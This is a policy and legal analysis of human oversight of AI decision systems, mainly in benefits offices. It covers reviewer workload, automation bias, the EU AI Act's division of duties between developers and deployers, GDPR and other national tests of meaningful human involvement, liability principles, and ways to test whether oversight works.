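In the grading workshops, two of the four groups designed an interface with a button to finish the whole task but none to accept individual answers. This would discourage people from regrading everything. It would also avoid records like Cigna's batches of signatures, which made it look as if someone had approved each item individually.

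### Fewer cases per reviewer

Air-traffic control is an example of oversight with proper resources. Gaube and colleagues describe a system in which software predicts where aircraft will go, warns of conflicts and recommends ways to avoid them. Controllers can accept, change or override a recommendation, and can switch off a function that is going wrong. Supervisors watch the workload in each sector of airspace and split a sector when it gets too busy.

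Behind them, experienced controllers keep testing the software, engineers trace the faults that controllers report, and developers retrain the models. The system logs every action. Changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses them. Many organisations also keep a basic backup that can land every aircraft safely if the main system fails.

This account describes how the arrangements are meant to work, and it still lists air traffic controllers' workload as a risk. A benefits office can't afford most of these arrangements and has less need for them, since its mistakes don't cause collisions. But it can give someone a supervisor's power to reduce the load. If reviewers fall behind, that person should be able to raise the threshold for flagging cases or pause the system, without needing approval from whoever is responsible for the savings it is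 meant to deliver.

Managers may respond to a new hire by sending more drafts for review, much as a new expressway attracts more traffic in Lipsky's example. A limit therefore has to be a ratio, such as no more than 30 full checks per reviewer per day, rather than a number of reviewer positions.

### Not deploying the system

For public benefits, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub say the most effective way to limit harm is to consider whether an algorithm is appropriate for the situation, and to avoid it if not. If an agency does use one, they recommend that it budget people, time and money for oversight according to the risk, and create dedicated jobs for staff who have time to analyse and overturn decisions. They acknowledge that research has not yet established which forms of oversight work best in benefits offices, or what the training should contain,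 so agencies will have to monitor their own results.

They also want benefit recipients to have a say in whether an agency adopts a system and how it is designed. This could be one of the least demanding safeguards. A claimant paid every four weeks might have raised the two-payday problem, which a reviewer of finished drafts could miss for years, in a single meeting.

Not deploying the system also has drawbacks. The office would need 15 caseworkers to decide its claims by hand. If they also got 5 percent wrong, they would send out 15 errors a day, compared with 12.6 from the AI system and two reviewers. The case for keeping the old process is stronger if caseworkers make fewer mistakes, or if their mistakes are scattered while the system's mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. Before buying a system, an office can check a random sample of its past decisions to find out how common and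 how scattered its caseworkers' mistakes are.

### What a small office could afford

The remedies that fit within limited review capacity redirect checks rather than add them. The two reviewers have a combined 720 minutes a day. They could judge ten random drafts from scratch in 180 minutes and handle two planted drafts in 24. The remaining 516 minutes are enough for 43 ordinary checks, which could all go to refusals, starting with those with the lowest confidence scores. A written standard for what counts as an error and a monthly note telling reviewers which decisions were later overturned would add very little work.

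The office could not afford to have two people check every draft, build its own interface, or employ engineers to trace faults. Sampling also takes a larger share of a small office's resources, because detecting a given error rate requires about the same number of checks whether an office makes 3,000 decisions a month or 300,000. Small offices that use the same system would therefore do well to pool their results.

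Even with this plan, about 15 of the 60 refusals would go out unchecked each day. Checking those too would take another three hours a day, or half a staff post.

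## How the law divides oversight duties between developers and deployers

If the benefits office were in the EU, no law would clearly require it to pay for the extra half post. The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make human oversight possible and the deployer to find people to do it, but it doesn't require either of them to work out how many people are needed.

The Act calls developers "providers". An organisation that builds a system for its own use, as DWP did, counts as both provider and deployer. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Those purposes include hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits.

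### Article 13: instructions for the deployer

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use that give the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people. These requirements come from the article's current wording, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

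This could give reviewers some of the knowledge they usually lack. If a developer knew that its program misjudged claimants with two four-weekly paydays in one month, it would have to disclose the problem. If it had never noticed, it would probably say nothing, though a regulator might decide that the problem was foreseeable. The office would also have to pass the warning on to its reviewers.

The instructions must list the computing and hardware resources the system needs, and how often it needs maintenance. Article 13 has no matching requirement for staff, so the provider doesn't have to tell the office that a proper check takes 12 minutes or that 300 drafts a day would keep ten reviewers busy. The provider could include these figures among the oversight measures, but doing so would make the system look more expensive.

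### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The provider might build in a screen that holds back a refusal until the reviewer has opened the payslips, or it might instruct the deployer to have a trained caseworker check every refusal. Writing that instruction takes the provider almost no time, but with 60 refusals a day, following it would take all 720 minutes of the office's review time.

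The provider can't leave everything to the deployer, because the system's own design must allow effective oversight. It must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely

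Much of this list matches the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. But the provider can satisfy the fourth item with a working override function, which Polish counsellors already had. Article 14 does little about a manager who discourages people from using the override.

### Article 26: competent people, but how much time?

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention time. A regulator could argue that support includes time, or that someone given 2.4 minutes for a check that takes 12 has no real chance to use their competence. Both arguments seem reasonable, but no court has ruled on them because the article does not apply yet.

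Article 26(3) makes cases against understaffed deployers harder to win. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the duty to assign competent overseers does not affect "the deployer’s freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the provider's oversight measures. An office with too few reviewers could argue that staffing is its own decision. A better reading is that the office must carry out the measures but may choose how. Article 26(1) supports this reading by requiring deployers to take appropriate steps to follow the instructions for use.

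A lot therefore depends on the provider's instructions. If they require someone to compare every refusal with the payslips, an office that skips the comparison is not following them. If they only tell the office to ensure human oversight, it is much harder to show that the office has done anything wrong.

EU lawmakers have set explicit staffing requirements for other bodies. Article 28 requires the national authorities that approve certification bodies to have "an adequate number of competent personnel". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models also calls for them to give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate resources, including staff and funding. The benefits office's reviewers have no equally explicit claim to resources.

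Deployers must also monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider of what they find. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the regulator. So a reviewer who discovers the four-weekly pay problem should be able to report it, provided the office has told its staff how.

Article 27 may do more to expose a staffing shortage. Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights. They have to describe how often they will use the system and how they will implement human oversight, then send the results to the regulator. If the regulator learned that an office had two reviewers for 300 decisions a day, it could see that each reviewer would have to check 150. But the article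 does not require deployers to report the number of reviewers or the minutes per check, so whether the regulator gets these figures may depend largely on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to write.

Some deployers may not realise that they have these duties. An adviser writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says it is a common misconception that the duties are "the vendor's job".

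### Article 25: when a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the benefits office uses a general chatbot to decide claims, and the chatbot's developer did not intend that use, the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to test and document the system and make sure people can oversee it, which a small office could hardly do.

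The developer's intended purpose depends on its paperwork and marketing. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system sold for a wide range of uses is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes the high-risk ones. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. So two offices could use similar chatbots in the same way, and only one would become a provider.

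The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives new providers more help. The original provider must tell them about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give them technical documentation and access for testing where they need it to comply. Regulators can fine an original provider that refuses.

The original provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. An office that ignored such a warning would take on the provider's duties without a right to the help. An ordinary deployer does not get the testing access either and has to rely mainly on the instructions for use.

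### What changed in 2026

The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cobalt, postponed most of the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as benefits and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

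Systems already on the market by the new dates will generally be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that bought a recruitment tool in 2027 could therefore keep using it indefinitely without these oversight duties, as long as its design stays largely the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

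The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

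General training may not have helped reviewers much anyway. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it, and flawed advice still misled them. But the change lowers the main requirement the Act currently places on what reviewers know. Article 26 will require overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary" competence and training, though for Annex III systems that duty does not start until December 2027.

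### Missing standards

Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Providers who follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so a standard on human oversight could give developers a way to test whether a system can be "effectively overseen". The Commission asked the European standards bodies for a set of standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

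The Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, and no later than the dates that now apply. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Providers may have to comply in December 2027 without an oversight standard, which could also have happened under the Commission's proposal.

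The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. The guidelines could settle whether "necessary support" includes enough time.

### Whether a human reviewer makes a system less risky

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a deployer cannot take its system out of the high-risk category by adding a reviewer. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the guidelines base classification under Annex III solely on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A system for deciding benefit claims therefore remains high-risk however many people review its drafts.

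The guidelines are not binding, but under this interpretation, adding a human reviewer does not keep a system from being classified as high-risk, which removes one motive for nominal oversight. Article 14 requires human oversight for systems that are already high-risk.

Another exemption in the Act does partly depend on human review. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. One condition covers systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its system qualifies.

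Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a gap in this exemption. People may rely too heavily on a system that is only meant to support them, but the exemption sets no standard for what the reviewer must do. And because exempt systems are not high-risk, Article 14's oversight rules don't apply to them.

The gap is limited because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things such as people's work, finances or behaviour. Many systems that score benefit claimants or job applicants do this. The exemption seems more likely to matter for tools that check the consistency of past decisions or prepare files.

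### Who has to deal with automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not explicitly place an equivalent duty on the deployer.

This division does not match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the working environment, much of the training and whom it holds accountable. A provider could address awareness by putting a clear warning about automation bias on every screen, but the cause would remain if the benefits office still gave reviewers 2.4 minutes per draft.

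Laux and Ruschemeier offer two readings of the Act that would reduce the mismatch. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that providers should have to show that their warnings work. They also think Article 26 plausibly obliges deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias, as far as deployers control its causes. Otherwise, nobody has a duty to do so where the bias occurs. Both readings are sensible, but a company wanting to do the minimum could point out that the text requires only awareness and places that duty only on the provider.

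The focus on automation bias could also make reviewers distrust AI too much. A provider worried about breaking the rule might design a system that encourages people to overrule it. The deployer and the people it makes decisions about would then be harmed when reviewers rejected correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this, preferring some human error to letting machines gradually take over decisions.

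### Why a breach is hard to prove

Breaching the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, so a benefits office might not face one.

Suppose a reviewer approves a wrong refusal and the claimant complains. To establish automation bias, the regulator has to show more than a mistake, because the reviewer might have misread a payslip or reached the same wrong answer without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision will rarely prove bias, because psychologists identify it from many decisions, usually in experiments. Recreating the office's work as an experiment would probably cost too much. There is no standard test for automation bias, and courts might not give one much weight, since psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for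 unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

They conclude that expert testimony is the most practical route. A psychologist could examine what the provider told reviewers about the bias and how long they spent on each decision. Records like Cigna's, which showed an average of 1.2 seconds spent per claim, would make this easy. But the Act's general rules on logs do not specifically require recording how long a reviewer took. Logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result only for remote biometric identification, such as face matching.

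An office that plants errors to measure how many its reviewers catch would have much better evidence. But a low score could help a regulator or claimant prove a case against the office, which might discourage offices from measuring.

It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. A provider states that its system is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer's overseer may still consider it fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. Nobody can say that bias led the overseer to accept the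 result without being able to say whether accepting it was wrong.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Some data protection rules depend on whether a person made the decision at all. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Organisations could easily avoid the rule if a human signature were enough to make a decision not "solely" automated.

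In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated people's likelihood of repaying loans and sold the scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The German court that referred the case said that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

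Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the judgment to mean that a decision counts as automated if the automated result was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it. They conclude that a deployer could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. If the benefits office had trained reviewers with full authority who accepted nearly every draft, Article 22 could still apply to its decisions.

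This test is probably easier to apply than one based on awareness, because a court can look at how often people follow the system. But a high agreement rate, like the one for VioGén in Spain, doesn't show whether anyone is checking the system's output, so a court that relied on that rate alone would treat careful and careless offices the same way.

The judgment also placed responsibility on the organisation that understood the score. The Court was concerned that people would otherwise be unable to find out how SCHUFA had calculated it, since the bank would generally not know. Buyers of AI systems often don't know how their systems produce results either. However, SCHUFA held the personal data and calculated the scores itself. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a developer who only supplies software usually has no influence over how the deployer processes data, so the GDPR's duties for that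 processing normally stay with the deployer.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

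The Act also makes it easier to take solely automated decisions lawfully. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, an organisation mainly has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

An organisation therefore has less to gain from pretending that a person decided. It can admit that the system did and offer a human review to those who ask. But people who don't know that a decision is wrong are unlikely to ask, and Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Reviewers also need enough time to handle the requests properly, or the shortage of time will just move from the first decision to the appeal.

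### California's three requirements

California has a more detailed test. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A business can show that a person was involved only if that person does three things:

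- knows how to interpret and use the system's output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The middle requirement is the most useful. Even a well-qualified reviewer would fail it by signing 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file. The rules do not set a minimum review time, but a business would struggle to explain how someone analysed all the relevant information in two minutes if that normally takes 12.

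If human involvement falls short of California's test, the business must tell people about the technology before using it and answer their requests for information. In many cases it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person. A business whose reviewers meet the test avoids these duties, so it has a reason to exaggerate what they do. The EU's draft guidelines try to avoid creating that incentive, but California at least specifies what reviewers must do for the business to be exempt. California's rules cover businesses rather than government agencies, so they would not help someone claiming public benefits.

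### The FDA's test for software that advises clinicians

US medical device law gives software developers a similar exemption. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device and so does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so tools like those in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments are still medical devices.

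The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains what a developer should give the clinician, including the patient information the software used, a plain account of how it reaches a recommendation, and its known limitations. A program that recommends a drug because of a patient's kidney test and cites the relevant clinical guideline could meet this standard, while one that gives only an unexplained risk score would have more difficulty.

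Unlike Article 26 of the AI Act, the FDA's guidance directly addresses time pressure. The FDA considers a clinician facing an urgent decision unlikely to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions generally still counts as a medical device. The agency also recognises that urgency makes automation bias more likely.

But the test concerns the use the developer intended and the information it supplied. If a hospital took software meant for unhurried decisions and gave its doctors 30 seconds to act on each recommendation, the developer would still have passed the test. The FDA would then have left the checking to doctors who had no time to read the information they needed, even though it was on the screen.

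### Who pays when oversight fails

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people harmed by a defective AI system can claim compensation from the developer without proving carelessness. They must still show that the system was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and it is likely to be true.

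Suppose a defective AI system misses a serious condition, a hurried doctor approves its report, and the patient is harmed. The doctor's failure to catch the error does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, but the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

However, one wrong output does not prove that a system is defective, since even a very good system makes mistakes. Courts will ask how safe people are entitled to expect the product to be, given its instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A patient could argue that the developer should have foreseen that busy doctors would not make the checks its instructions called for. If courts accept that argument, developers will have a reason to design for doctors who have little time to check.

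The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system would usually have to appeal or rely on other laws. Claims against deployers still fall mainly under national rules on negligence and public liability. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

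Members of the US Congress are considering a different way to put liability on developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This seems to apply more clearly to an AI agent that deletes a stranger's files than to a wrong refusal letter that a reviewer approved. With the letter, the developer could argue that the deployer took the harmful action.

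## How oversight duties should be divided

A developer who blames the deployer for a wrong refusal letter is appealing to the principle that whoever took the harmful step should answer for it. Other principles put more of the duty on the developer. The choice of principle matters most when the deployer is a small office that could not have checked the letter properly.

### Four principles

Suppose a town's benefits office handles 2,000 claims a month and buys a tool that scores each one from 0 to 100 for fraud risk. The developer set the tool to flag claims that score 70 or above, about 400 a month, and the office pays the rest automatically. The office has one investigator, who has 120 hours a month for checks. A proper check takes 30 minutes, so the investigator can do 240 a month. The other 160 claimants have to wait, or the investigator decides their claims without reading the files.

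| Principle | Who has the duty | Who should deal with the overload |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whoever controls the cause of the harm | The town for the investigator's hours, the developer for the time a check takes |
| Lowest cost | Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply | Depends on what each remedy costs |
| Knowledge | Whoever knows of the danger or could easily find out | The town, which can see the queue |
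| Benefit | Whoever gains from the system | Both, since the developer earns fees and the town stops fraud |

The lowest-cost principle comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. That often means holding the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, even if someone else did more to cause the accident.

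### Where the principles disagree

A check takes 30 minutes partly because the investigator has to look up payslips, tenancy records and past claims in three other programs. Suppose the developer could put all of these on one screen for £200,000, cutting the check to 18 minutes. The investigator could then get through all 400 claims. Without the new screen, the town would need another 80 hours of checking a month, which would cost £24,000 a year at £25 an hour. A hundred towns using the score would together spend £2.4 million a year.

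So the developer can fix the overload with far fewer resources, although each town controls its own staffing. The town could also raise the threshold to 80, which would flag only 240 claims. This would take no extra staff time, but the office would pay some fraudulent claims that the lower threshold would have flagged.

The person who finds a problem can also lack the means to fix it. Suppose 40 people live in a hostel in the town, and the score treats a shared address as a sign of fraud. The investigator works this out within a week, but only the developer can change the model. If the developer had included a list of exempt addresses that the investigator could edit, the investigator could fix the problem in a minute. Who can most easily prevent a harm therefore depends partly on what the developer has already built.

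If only those who know of a danger have a duty to prevent it, developers have a reason not to look for dangers. A developer that never watches people use its product won't learn that users miss the product's errors. The duty therefore has to cover dangers the developer could easily have found out about.

Assigning the duty by cost alone can put it on the wrong people. Welfare recipients may have been able to correct Robodebt's errors at the lowest cost, since some still had the payslips that would have disproved their debts. But they had not caused the errors and gained nothing from the system.

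The lowest-cost principle still seems the best starting point for deciding who must act, because it prevents the most harm for the money. The costs have to include what claimants lose, and the duty should stay with the organisations that chose to build or use the system. What each organisation knows then determines who has to warn whom. Who benefits is a better guide to who should pay than to who should act, since the organisation that gains most may be unable to fix the problem.

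### The argument for giving developers more duties

Developers often look like the cheapest people to prevent failures of oversight. The argument for giving them more duties goes like this:

1. Developers' design choices create much of the overseers' workload.
2. Many deployers will foreseeably lack the time or expertise to cope with it.
3. A product should be safe for its foreseeable users.
4. So developers should have to show that ordinary overseers can oversee their system.

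The town's score illustrates the first premise, since the developer chose both the default threshold and the screen. AI agents are another example, because the developer decides how often an agent asks for approval. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing an agent's behaviour over many steps costs too much for most deployers.

Developers can reply that they don't know local conditions. They may not know that the town's investigator also answers the telephone, or that the town has a hostel. They also don't control the workload and other working conditions that Laux and Ruschemeier name among the causes of automation bias.

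This limits what a developer can promise, but a developer can find out how long a check takes or how often an interrupted investigator misses an error without knowing every town. It can also write down its assumptions. According to Crootof and colleagues, US railway regulations already call for companies to document their assumptions about human performance in a form that lets them compare those assumptions with what happens in service. If the developer stated that it had assumed 30 uninterrupted minutes per claim, the town could see at once that its own office was different.

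Developers can argue against the second premise that staffing is the deployer's choice. The town could have hired a second investigator, and the developer couldn't force it to. This is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for every understaffed office. But the town can only make a sensible choice if it knows how much work the score will create. If the developer advertised five-minute checks in its sales brochure, the town would have expected 400 flags to take about 33 hours a month instead of the actual 200. If the developer gives an honest figure, the town should be responsible for its staffing decision.

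### Usability testing of medical devices

Makers of medical devices already work under something like the third premise. The US FDA's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that they design for a device's users and the places where it will be used. It recommends considering users' memory, literacy, emotional state and willingness to learn, along with conditions such as poor lighting.

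The guidance defines a "use error" as something a user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, is not solely due to a failure of the device, and did or could cause harm. The definition does not depend on whether the user was careless. One source of danger the guidance lists is a device that demands more physical, perceptual or cognitive ability than its users have. If the same approach applied to the fraud score, the developer could not dismiss an investigator's failure to catch an error as human error, and would have to ask whether the screen made that failure likely.

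The maker first identifies how people might misuse the device, then changes the design to prevent misuse or reduce its harm, and finally tests whether people can use the finished device safely. The FDA notes that many use errors are impossible to anticipate until someone simulates using the device and watches what happens. It also says the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, so it tells makers to decide which errors need attention mainly by how much harm they could do.

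*FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) describes guidance from May 2026 that sorts device applications into three categories, only one of which requires a full report with test results. For a minor change to an existing device, a short summary may be enough. If no user task could cause serious harm when done wrong, the maker explains why. Even a device with a task that could cause serious harm can avoid the full report, depending on how long people have safely used a similar interface, how complex the interface is, and how well existing measures control the risk.

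AI regulators could borrow this approach. A tool that sorts the town's post would need only a short explanation, while a fraud score that can lead to someone losing their income would need a test with investigators.

The comparison is limited, partly because the device guidance focuses on the user interface, whereas the town's main problem is the number of claims. An investigator who refuses an honest claimant may also never learn of the mistake, while a nurse who sets a pump wrongly may find out within hours. A short test can't show whether people will still be paying attention after six months. A test of AI oversight would therefore need planted errors and a realistic workload, followed by further checks once the system was in use.

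### Careless deployers and expensive tests

Stricter duties for developers could make deployers careless. If the score were certified as one that investigators can oversee, the town's manager might take the certificate as proof that the investigator was overseeing it, and move the investigator to other work for half the week. The town would then be less safe than if the manager had worried about the score.

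A certificate could reduce this risk by applying only under the conditions of the test, such as 30 minutes per claim and at most 240 claims per investigator each month. A town that broke these conditions would lose its protection. The FDA makes a related distinction between use errors and "abnormal use", meaning deliberate misuse or recklessness that no reasonable design could prevent. Misreading a confusing screen is a use error, but ordering staff to refuse every flagged claim without opening it is closer to abnormal use. The developer shouldn't be held responsible when a manager gives such an order.

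Testing also costs money, and developers would pass the cost on to their customers. If a test of the fraud score cost £50,000 and the developer spread that over 100 towns, each would pay £500 more, compared with £50,000 if it ran its own test. But a specialised product with four customers would cost each of them £12,500 more, and its developer might stop offering it. Small deployers could then have fewer products to choose from, all from large developers.

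This is a serious cost, and regulators could reduce it by paying for shared tests or accepting one test for several similar products. A lighter test for every small developer would be a worse solution, because losing benefits harms people just as much when the system involved is a niche product. The case for developer duties is therefore strongest for widely sold systems that can do serious harm. It is weaker for a system that one organisation commissions for itself, since the developer can't spread the cost and the deployer may know more about how people will use the system.

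### Proof before use

Green would put the burden of proof on the government agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would assume that human oversight will fail unless it has evidence that oversight works. None of the 41 oversight policies Green surveyed required anyone to test people and algorithms together before an agency adopted a system.

Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the division of work would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make the decision with little human involvement. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed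 cases, people should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

Comparing a claimant's declared income with a tax record needs little discretion, so the town could largely automate it. Deciding whether a discrepancy is fraud requires judging the person's circumstances and honesty. Even if a score is accurate, the town would need evidence that using it improves investigators' decisions.

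That evidence would come from experiments. Developers would first test the system with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, to find out where people go wrong and what helps. Developers and the agency would then test it with practitioners. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it, for example by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group than another.

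The agency would also need democratic approval. Green's model is a 2018 rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. A department publishes a report on the technology's proposed uses and effects, and the council discusses it at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the plan.

At present, an agency can promise oversight without showing that it works. The proposal would correct that and make it harder for leaders to blame their staff. Green argues that leaders who adopt a flawed algorithm with no evidence that staff can oversee it should not be able to blame staff for failing at a task "that never should have been expected of them".

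But a town with one investigator can't run experiments, and its council would depend on a report from the office that wants the system. Green's proposal would work better if the developer had to supply test results and the town only had to show that its own office resembled the one in the test. The proposal also covers only governments, so a private employer could buy a hiring tool without meeting its requirements.

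### Rules for the whole system

Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the human, the machine and the organisation around them as one system. They disagree about how good algorithms are. Price expects medical AI to do tremendous good and doubts that doctors will often improve it, while Crootof is much more sceptical of autonomous systems. But they agree that a law requiring only that a person be present will not make a system work.

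They first recommend that lawmakers state the human overseer's purpose. An overseer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one who is there to explain decisions needs to understand how the machine reached them but doesn't need the power to change them. If lawmakers don't want to choose, they can make developers or deployers state the purpose. Regulators could then fine those who refuse and supervise less closely those who give a well-supported answer. The town would have to state whether its investigator is there to catch wrong flags or to let the office say that no computer ever refused a claim.

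They describe three ways in which US regulators already do this kind of work:

- Railway rules are very detailed. Designers of automatic train controls must keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, and displays may use no more than seven colours.
- Nuclear regulators require control rooms that reflect the latest research on how people work with machines, and leave the details to guidance that runs to 563 pages.
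- Medical device regulators require testing for some devices but give makers general principles to follow.

A detailed rule for benefits offices could limit how many flagged claims each investigator handles. General guidance would suit a wider range of offices, but would also make it easier for a reluctant manager to dispute what it requires.

Oversight in Poland failed for several reasons at once. Regulating the whole system suits such cases better than a rule aimed only at the developer or only at the reviewer. But Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that all their examples come from fields where failures often kill or injure people and expert agencies regulate heavily. This much regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. A benefits regulator would also need staff who understand both software and casework.

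### Checklists and experiments

Whichever organisation is responsible for oversight, someone has to check whether it has met its duty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists detailed questions for hiring systems, including who is responsible for oversight and whether the developer and deployer keep exchanging feedback as new risks appear. These questions are useful, particularly the one about responsibility, because the developer and deployer may each assume that the other is handling oversight.

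But the town could pass such an audit while its investigator refused 160 claims without reading them, because the investigator would be trained and have a working override button. Adding an item on minutes per claim would help, and Langer and colleagues mention limits on how long a person should do oversight work without a break. However, nobody can list every condition that matters.

The developer could test whether oversight works by asking 20 investigators from different towns to check 15 flagged claims each, at 30 minutes a claim. Five of the 15 claimants would be honest, so the investigators would review 100 wrong flags in total. If they cleared 80 of them, the estimated success rate would be 80 percent, with a margin of at least eight points either way. Another 20 investigators could check the same claims without the score, to see whether the score made decisions better or worse. The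 investigators' time would cost £7,500, and designing the test and analysing the results would add to that.

Researchers already run experiments of this size. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites one in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made while using the AI.

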